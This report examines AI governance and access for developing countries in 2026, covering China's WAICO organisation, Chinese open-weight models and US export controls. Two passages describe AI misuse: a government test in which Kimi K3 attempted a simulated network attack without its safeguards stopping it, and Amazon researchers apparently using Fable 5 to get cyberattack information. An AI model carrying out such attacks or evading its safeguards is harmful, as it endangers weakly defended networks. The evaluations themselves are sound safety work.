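The 22 countries named in the table have about 2.7 billion people, a third of humanity, but roughly half of those people live in China. No member of the European Union signed in July, nor did the United States or Canada. Many governments that sent representatives to the conference in Shanghai also did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

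India is the largest developing country that seems not to have signed. Reports of the signing mention Pakistan and Indonesia but not India, whose signature would have been bigger news than either. Mexico, Argentina and Colombia are also not among the signatories.

India's reasons are poorly documented, but some can be guessed. It has a disputed border with China, and its rival Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. It has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. India has its own engineers and a huge home market, so it needs an outside organisation less than Togo does to make itself heard. For the Latin American countries, close trade with the United States may be reason enough to wait.

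### What the agreement provides

Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote international cooperation and governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Its members also commit to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", Chinese diplomatic language that officials in Beijing have long used for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

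WAICO is "independent", so it is not part of the UN, and the General Assembly will have no authority over its budget or programme. An organisation can follow the purposes of the UN Charter without belonging to the UN. Guterres's presence at the ceremony gave WAICO some prestige but created no legal tie. WAICO could still negotiate a formal relationship with the UN later, as many independent organisations have done.

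When Russia accepted the agreement in November, its government told the Foreign Ministry to notify the government of China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. China therefore appears to be the depositary, the party that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined. The job is mostly clerical, but governments often give it to the UN secretary-general when they want a treaty to look neutral.

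Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers WAICO's purposes and its seat. It leaves out the bodies that will run WAICO, the voting rules, the funding and the number of ratifications needed before the agreement takes effect. These are the most important parts for a country deciding whether to join.

If each member has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, Togo's vote will formally count as much as China's. The thirteen or more African members, voting together, could then block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. If votes depend on financial contributions, China could dominate. China has about 26% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in Beijing, and can block the most important decisions alone because they need 75%. Deciding by consensus would give every member a veto, which protects small countries but tends to produce vague decisions.

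The funding may matter more than the votes. The UN charges its members mainly according to national income. China pays about 20% of the regular UN budget, Russia about 2% and Brazil about 1.4%, while most other WAICO members pay very little. If WAICO divided its costs in the same proportions, China would probably owe more than three quarters of the budget. That would be fair to poorer members such as Togo, but WAICO's staff might hesitate to oppose a government that hosted them and paid most of their salaries.

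### Setting rules, coordinating and giving aid

The most concrete list of WAICO's functions is in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, an association of communications authorities from mostly post-Soviet countries. It lists harmonising technical standards, ensuring that different countries' systems can work together, and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's broader objectives include increasing access to AI technologies and services.

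None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a company, ban a model or punish a member. As described, it would coordinate its members, who would apply its decisions only if they chose to. That makes it far weaker than the World Trade Organization, whose members can bring cases against one another and retaliate if they win.

Technical standards can still become rules in practice, even though WAICO has no power to make anyone follow them. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America, who attended the conference, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the open questions in discussions of AI agents included whether agents from different countries could work together and which technical standards should govern their dealings. If WAICO recommended a standard designed by a Chinese company, and ministries in Indonesia and Brazil then bought only software that followed it, a developer in Jakarta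 who wanted to sell to the government would have to follow it too.

A common standard could help small countries as well as China. A ministry that can choose between compatible products is less dependent on a single supplier, and a start-up can sell the same product in several countries. The result depends on who writes the standard. WAICO would do more for governments without engineers if it paid for experts to work on their behalf.

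The organisation's role in giving aid is even less settled. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised on 9 November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. China could let WAICO distribute the training places that Xi promised, so that the countries receiving them helped to decide who went and what they learned. Or it could keep running such programmes through its own ministries and use WAICO only to discuss them. Xi announced WAICO and the pledges in the same speech but did not put the organisation in charge of them.

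*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the government newspaper Российская газета, reports that WAICO is meant to prevent digital inequality, which the race to develop AI could worsen. If WAICO does this mainly by increasing access to services, it will add little to its members' own capacity.

### Ratification by China and Russia

A government that signs a treaty usually declares that it intends to join. The treaty binds it only after a further step, normally ratification, and often only after enough other governments have done the same. The title "founding member" therefore overstates the status of many of the 38.

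The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's parliament between its yearly sessions, ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported it together with that day's votes on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and water. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify. The state newspaper Economic Daily praised the government for taking less than four months and argued that AI governance could not wait.

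Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then accepted the agreement in a decree that the government published on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. Other members may take longer. Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, to the ceremony in Shanghai, but its Congress normally has to approve a treaty before it binds the country.

WAICO may not need to wait for all of them. The International Organization for Mediation, another body that China initiated, needed only three ratifications. It opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, less than five months after 33 countries signed its convention. If WAICO's threshold is similarly low, it could start work with a few full members, and many of the early decisions would be made before the others joined.

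In his November statement, Guo spoke of making WAICO operational and invited more countries to join. He did not name a head, a budget or a first project. That is not unusual so soon after a signing, but governments that wanted help with computing power or engineers had nothing to apply for yet.

### A voice for whom, and over what?

The case for WAICO starts from the 118 countries that are absent from global discussions of AI governance. Economic Daily made the official case in November, complaining that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented. The first complaint is fair. WAICO gave small countries a rare chance to join an international body at the beginning, before its procedures were settled. Togo sent its minister of digital transformation, Cina Lawson, to sign, and Brunei sent its minister of transport and infocommunications, according to Fudan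 University (2026). Both ministers run the departments that would use whatever WAICO provides, which suggests that the two countries expect practical help as well as a diplomatic gesture.

Founding another organisation is harder to reconcile with the complaint about fragmentation. A ministry with two people working on AI must now follow WAICO as well as the UN, its regional bodies and the technical committees. It might reasonably send them to whichever of these offers the most funding.

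WAICO also gives developing countries a voice mainly with China, the only identified member with companies near the frontier of AI. The United States is not a member, so American companies can ignore WAICO's decisions unless its members write them into their own laws. This limits what developing countries can achieve through WAICO, but China's position could also make it useful in a way its founders don't advertise, because a group of governments can ask Beijing for better terms more easily than a single government can.

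The case that WAICO extends Chinese influence is strong too. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified first and will probably pay for most of it. It also has the most products to sell to the other members. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States on AI governance, and as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Canada and France launched in 2020. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica may explain the enthusiasm for WAICO in 2026, but not its origin, because Li proposed WAICO several months before Pax Silica began.

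Such influence does not have to harm the other members. Washington gained influence by hosting the WorldBank, and many poor countries still wanted the loans. The more serious worry is a conflict between a member's interests and Beijing's. Johanna Costigan doubts that the July documents will convince people that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model with its own government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities. The project is close to what Xi recommended when he defended cultural distinctiveness, but it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. No WAICO member has Taiwan's dispute with China, but several could one day want something that Beijing dislikes, such as a rule requiring Chinese companies to disclose how their models handle political questions.

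### Is this offer better than earlier ones?

Schaefer finds this offer "more attractive than most", but points out that China's earlier attempts to establish organisations for governing technology have not been particularly successful. One example is the World Internet Conference, which China turned from an annual event into an international organisation in 2022. Its members are mainly companies, institutions and individual experts, and it has not become a place where governments settle rules for the internet. WAICO already has more government involvement, since it starts with a treaty and 38 governments.

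The offer is also better suited to what developing countries lack. Few governments urgently wanted another forum on internet governance, because their citizens could already use the internet under the existing arrangements. Developing countries object to both the price of AI and the rules governing it, and an organisation that offered cheap technology and a vote would address both complaints.

So far WAICO has promised more of that combination than it has delivered. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is China's most successful attempt at founding an international institution, and it attracted Britain, Germany and France as well as poorer countries. But the bank had planned capital of $100 billion, a clear purpose, and voting rules that governments could read before committing themselves. WAICO will need something equivalent, perhaps a fixed amount of computing time for each member,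 to attract countries that do not already want to please Beijing.

Schaefer wrote that she would not be convinced until a broader range of countries signed. The later signatures only partly meet her condition. Viet Nam has territorial disputes with China, and Georgia and Tanzania add some variety, but Iran was easy to recruit. Chinese state media seem comfortable with a friendly membership, judging by the title of CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026). India or Mexico would be more convincing additions because both could manage without WAICO.

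The behaviour of existing members may be an even better sign. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its leading models, as it was reportedly considering in July, WAICO will be the obvious place for Brazil or Togo to object, and the response will show how much influence membership gives them.

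## Do open Chinese models narrow the gap?

Chinese open-weight models give poorer countries much better AI than they could otherwise afford, but they do less for countries that lack computers and engineers. The best one is about three months behind the best closed model, and anyone can download it for free. But running a model of that size takes equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most organisations in poorer countries will benefit from smaller models they can adapt themselves, or from large ones they rent from a company abroad.

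### What a country can do with the weights

Customers can download an open-weight model and run it themselves instead of sending questions to the developer's computers. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) classed DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as open weight rather than open source, because they come without their training data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the usual definition of open source AI requires. A health ministry that has only the weights can run and change a model, but it can't check which medical texts the model was trained on.

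Weights alone are still very useful. The imaginary company in Malawi that wants to advise farmers in Chichewa could download a model and train it further on local recordings and farming manuals. This process, called fine-tuning, needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch. The company could then run the model on its own machine, so no supplier could switch it off and farmers' questions would stay in the country. If it had no suitable machine, it could pay a hosting company to run the model, and switch to another if the first raised its prices.

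Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, Uganda, has done much of this. It further trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 on Ugandan languages, of which there are about forty. In 2025 it released the results as Sunflower, a pair of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and reported that they understood most of those languages better than any other model. Sunbird was judging its own work, but the result is easy to believe because few other developers had worked on these languages.

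AI Singapore, a government programme, also chose Qwen for a version of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION in November 2025, after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Singapore is rich, but SEA-LION also covers Burmese and other languages of much poorer neighbours.

### Why a free download is not free to use

Sunbird and AI Singapore both started from medium-sized models. The main reason to do so is memory, because a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), but they can round it to 4 bits (half a byte), usually with only a small loss of quality. At half a byte each, 32 billion parameters need about 16 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a good laptop or a single graphics card, while one trillion need about 500 GB.

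The model that Moonshot announced on the day of Xi's speech is much larger. Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. The H100, a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, has 80 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, larger version | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
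| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

At $30,000 each, the eighteen chips for K3 would cost $540,000, not including servers, cooling or staff. At full load they would draw about 12.6 kilowatts day and night, which is a problem where the power fails every afternoon. Eighteen chips would also be too few in practice, because the system needs working memory for every conversation in progress. K3 can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and a long document uses a lot of that memory.

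K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, to produce each token. This makes it much cheaper to run than expected for its size but does little to reduce the memory required, because the next token may use a different 104 billion.

Renting is usually the better choice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3's successor. Suppose 100,000 Malawian farmers each ask one question a week, and every question and every answer takes 500 tokens. Each exchange would cost 0.6 cents, so the bill for the year would be about $31,000, and the price of those eighteen chips would cover it for seventeen years. The real bill could be several times higher, because providers charge for a model's reasoning as output and Chichewa tends to take more tokens than English.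 Even so, a small company would need very many users before buying the chips made sense.

Smaller models can run locally but give worse answers. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. That is a large drop, since the top score in October was in the fifties. It may matter less with time. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less earlier, according to its summary *Open-weight models*. Models of that quality are probably good enough for a farming adviser.

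### Who uses them

The best figures by country are for DeepSeek, and they are now a year old. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributed this to the chatbot being free and not requiring a credit card, and to Chinese companies such as Huawei promoting it through partnerships and telephone services. American companies restrict or don't offer their services in several of the countries where DeepSeek's share is highest, so some of its users had little choice.

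Most of these people were probably using DeepSeek's app, which runs on DeepSeek's computers. The app was free, but the company could change it or start charging at any time. The open weights made little direct difference to them.

Developers use the weights more directly. Mozilla's figures for August 2026 come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight of its ten most used models by volume of text were open weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google there that month in the number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are a particular group of programmers, and these totals don't separate usage by country or count anyone who runs Qwen or Kimi on a private machine. Sunflower is therefore better evidence of what Qwen has done for a poor country than usage rankings are.

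Mozilla also helped survey more than 1,400 developers about what makes open models hard to use. The most common answer overall was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27% of developers and by 28% in both South Asia and South America. In South Asia, more developers (39%) named security, privacy or legal compliance. The results do not include Africa as a region. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products, which Mozilla attributed to poor tools rather than the quality of the models.

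### Three months behind, or eight

On 3 December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed models. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, and the first publicly available closed model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader by December, scored 368. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the strongest model a country can currently download is Chinese.

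Other tests give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, and in October it put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a spring estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro of about eight months by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. The results differ partly because the testers chose different models and months, and partly because they measured different things, which matters because developers tend to tune their models for well-known public tests. Raschka also noted that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

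A delay of three or even eight months would hardly matter to a clinic that wants to translate a leaflet about malaria. But these estimates are all for the largest open models, and a clinic that can only run a model that fits on one graphics card faces a longer delay.

### What the models avoid

Chinese law requires AI companies to filter political content, and the filtering also affects users abroad. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European research institute. The models Pan and Xu tested are old by now, but newer Chinese models still refuse such questions.

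*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a July test of how models handle political claims, compared harmless claims with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western news and human rights reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about the harmless claims but only 18% of requests about the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance rate fell by 64 percentage points. For more than half of the nineteen models tested, the rate fell by less than ten points.

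Some of this filtering happens outside the model. Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before K3 could answer them. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights avoids these blocks, but not the caution that K3 learned in training. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through Moonshot's service but answered all 20 through another host. Four of the 20 were about a Chinese state-owned bank, and six were about the video game company Nintendo, which the filter apparently blocked by mistake.

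The problem is rare in ordinary work. Eight Chinese models in the same study made 23,736 attempts at financial questions and refused 18 times, mostly because a company report quoted Xi Jinping. A farmer asking about maize is unlikely to notice. A journalist in Zambia investigating a loan from a Chinese state bank has more reason to worry, especially because a model may give a bland answer instead of refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of political questions in Chinese but 2% in English, where they were more likely to refuse outright.

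The language of the question also affected answers in other tests. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, about 26% of its answers in Chinese matched the Communist Party's position, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, which is mildly good news for Latin America and the Middle East. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models, including Western ones, describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, probably because so much of the Chinese text they learned from comes from state media.

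Researchers disagree about whether developers who build on a Chinese model can remove its filtering. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model did not inherit the censorship. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which censorship in the older DeepSeek R1 carried over to models trained from it. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so its training material may have contained little political censorship to inherit. A developer in Kampala who starts from Qwen has reason to test the resulting model on subjects that matter locally.

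For most users in poor countries, the models' weak grasp of local languages will be a bigger nuisance than censorship. Alibaba's list of the 119 languages and dialects that Qwen 3 supports includes Swahili but not Chichewa. Open weights let others fix this, as Sunbird did, but only if they have the recordings, the skills and some computing time.

### Too few chips and too little revenue

Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, so they have trouble serving a sudden increase in foreign customers.

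Releasing the weights gets around part of the shortage, because hosts outside China can generally buy better chips than Moonshot can. Moonshot released K3's weights about ten days after the announcement, and by 27 July seven hosting companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, as Willison (2026) noted. A customer in Ghana could therefore use a Chinese model running on American chips in a European data centre.

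Competition between hosts should push prices down, but it had little effect on K3's price at first. Most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may be one reason. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The farming company in Malawi is far below that limit, but the large hosts it would rent from are not. DeepSeek has used the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

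Chinese developers also need revenue. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that the rising cost of training frontier models makes it increasingly tempting to keep them closed and charge for access. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has had public shareholders to satisfy since it listed in January 2026. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla counts as the first list-price increase for an open model. Other hosts can undercut such an increase when a model's weights are open, if their own costs allow it, a protection that customers of closed models lack.

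So far the companies have kept releasing their best work. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, priced a third below K3, and published the weights on 4 November. The lower price suggests that the model is cheaper to run or that competition is fierce, but it doesn't prove that the chip shortage is over.

### Beijing's export rules

The Chinese government could also stop the releases. In the weeks before Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that the limits might apply only to future ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had already suggested a tiered system in which developers would only have to register basic open tools, more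 advanced tools would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would be kept within China or not published.

A draft the ministry published on 16 October would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still freely use Chinese models that contain controlled technology through websites, apps and other online services. The controls would apply when somebody deploys such a model abroad. Open-source exports would get simpler licences, and anything already public would be exempt.

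The draft is milder than the July report suggested. Unfortunately for developing countries, it puts government oversight on the kind of use that would let them run and adapt a model themselves, but not on the kind that keeps them dependent on a supplier.

The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI to write malicious software. That danger is real. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test in which K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Many government offices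 in poor countries have networks like that, so open weights put them at risk too. In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute thought it was unclear whether Beijing was more worried about dangerous AI or about losing its know-how.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, and the public consultation on it closed on 15 November. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that people abroad had been using DeepSeek's models all along. The social media account also told companies they could carry on business "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for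 overseas use* (2026). Moonshot's release of the K3.1 Pro weights two weeks later suggests that this was true, at least for the moment.

If Beijing did become stricter, the weights already on a server in Kampala would keep working but fall further behind the closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

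## What do the United States and the United Nations offer?

The United States mainly offers to sell American AI to developing countries, while the United Nations offers them a say in how governments manage AI. By early December 2026, neither had put much money into AI for poorer countries. The US government also decides who may buy the most advanced American chips. Xi was objecting to this kind of decision when he complained in Shanghai about "overstretching the national security concept".

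### What "overstretching" means

Chinese officials use the phrase for governments that restrict ordinary trade by calling it a security matter. A government has a narrow security reason for refusing to sell chips to a laboratory designing missiles, and a much broader one for refusing to sell to any company in the same country because one might pass the chips on. The broad rule may still be sensible, since chips are easy to resell and a seller rarely knows what happens inside a customer's data centre, but it also shuts out many companies that were doing nothing dangerous.

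Xi was mainly defending Chinese companies, which American chip controls hurt the most. Most other developing countries can still buy the chips, although the rules became stricter for some of them in November.

### Who needs a licence for chips

American exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and to much of the Middle East and Central Asia since 2023. They also need one for countries under American arms embargoes, including some of the world's poorest, such as Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They do not need one for Kenya, Ghana or Malawi.

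That nearly changed in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. It formally cancelled the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

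The same document introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning resale to somebody who could not have bought the chips legally. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if they report what they send.

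Chinese companies had also legally avoided the older controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply a "significant" volume of computing power from advanced American chips to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that were already supplying it have 90 days to get a licence.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Position in early December |
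|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreigners barred from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Late June | Request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | Wider release followed in July |
| 19 November | Chip licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries | In force |
| 19 November | Licences for renting out computing power to Chinese companies | In force |
| 19 November | Formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced |

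The Bureau of Industry and Security gives military reasons for the new restrictions. It argues that a foreign government could use models trained on these chips to design weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. It narrowed the rule somewhat by exempting the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. But otherwise the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese arms maker need the same licence. Officials will consider applications case by case.

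The bureau also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule could face import restrictions or new licence requirements of their own. That gives the governments of countries that export a lot to the United States a strong reason to police their data centres on Washington's behalf.

### Do the controls keep poorer countries out?

Export rules probably make little difference in most of Africa. American exporters have been free to sell AI chips to most countries south of the Sahara all along, yet the region still has very little data-centre capacity. Unreliable electricity, expensive credit and a shortage of customers explain far more of that than export rules do.

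The November rule matters more in countries like Thailand, where companies can afford the chips. A Thai company that wants to build a data centre must now wait for a licence and may not get it, while an American competitor there can import the same chips after some paperwork. People in Thailand may have as much computing power as before, but they are more likely to rent it from an American owner, so the rule could slow the growth of the country's own capacity.

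Two of the five countries, Indonesia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. But the rule also covers Singapore, a longtime American partner, and does not apply to many of the organisation's other members, so it does not appear to be a punishment for signing.

The restrictions on renting could also affect people far from any data centre. Chinese developers such as Moonshot were already short of computing power in July. If they can no longer rent chips in Malaysia, they will probably have less spare capacity for cheap services in Africa, although other hosts can still run their open-weight models. The size of these effects is still a guess, because the rule had been in force for barely two weeks by early December.

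### The order against Claude

The June order on Anthropic's models was much broader than the chip rules, but it lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

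The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry one out, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that the company's response to the government's concerns had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

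Both sides had a point. AI models can already break into small, badly protected networks, so a government could reasonably worry about a weakness in a leading model's safeguards. But the order went by people's nationality rather than what they might do with the model, and an American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. The government's letter to the company also gave no specific details of its concern. Xi's complaint about overstretching fits this order better than it fits most of the chip rules.

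Anthropic added safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), more than two weeks before Xi spoke. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Poorer countries lost very little in practice. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when access ended, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The order probably did more damage to confidence. A bank in Nairobi that builds its customer service on an American model now knows that the US government can cut it off in an evening, for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such controls give other countries a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive partners.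 Few developing countries can build their own, and China is the obvious alternative partner. George Chen of The Asia Group said in KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026) that Beijing saw a chance to look like the more stable partner. Beijing's own draft controls on AI exports somewhat weaken its claim to stability.

### American AI as a package

The US government also wants to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote the whole American AI stack to foreign buyers, and the department asked for proposals in April 2026. (It renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program this autumn, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

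Companies apply in groups, called consortia, under the conditions in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium must offer five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for a field such as farming or health care. An American company must lead the group. At least 51% of the value of the hardware should normally come from the United States, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. No member, subcontractor or local partner may belong to a "country of concern", a category that includes China.

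The programme allows open-weight models, but not Chinese ones. That would probably rule out Sunflower, which Sunbird AI in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Ugandan ministry that wanted a model able to understand most of the country's languages would then have to get it outside the programme.

The scheme leaves some room for local companies. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the hardware or the model in a package for its own country, as a "National Champion Enterprise". This could suit India, which has companies like Sarvam AI, but it won't help a country without such a company. Training for local workers is optional.

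Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program by the end of June. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the commercial diplomacy involved. On 16 November the department chose the first 33 consortia, which are led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026).

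American diplomats will present the 33 packages to foreign governments as a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen groups also get faster reviews of their export licences and introductions to federal lenders. They are not guaranteed a licence, loan or customer. Lenders will still apply their usual standards, which is a problem for governments with poor credit records. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support with a single deal without offering all five layers. This may be more useful to a country that needs only servers or only an application for its clinics.

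The programme's first result is a list of sellers, and it is unclear how many sales the government will have caused. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Poor countries have the most reason to worry about that, because companies already have good reasons to sell to rich ones. The rules favour proposals for places where a buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern. A government already talking to Huawei may therefore get more attention from American diplomats than one that no supplier has approached.

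The largest recent deal went to a rich country. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, or about one for every ten residents (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). American companies will operate up to 200,000 of them in their own data centres, and Qatar's national AI company can have the rest. Qatar had to accept strict rules on who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. American officials seem to think they can manage the risk of chips being diverted if the buyer is rich enough to make the effort worthwhile.

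### Pax Silica

Unlike the export programme, Pax Silica is meant to help its members work together on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and shipping. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and early members included Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and the Philippines. IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026.

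Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) that the group had 24 members by then and that 35 countries had signed its statement on the opportunities of AI. He called Pax Silica flexible and "a two-way street" between Washington and the other members. Pax Silica does not promise places to the Global South as a whole, as China does. A country with something the supply chain needs, such as Argentina with its lithium or the Philippines with its nickel and factories, is a more attractive member than Malawi, which has less to offer.

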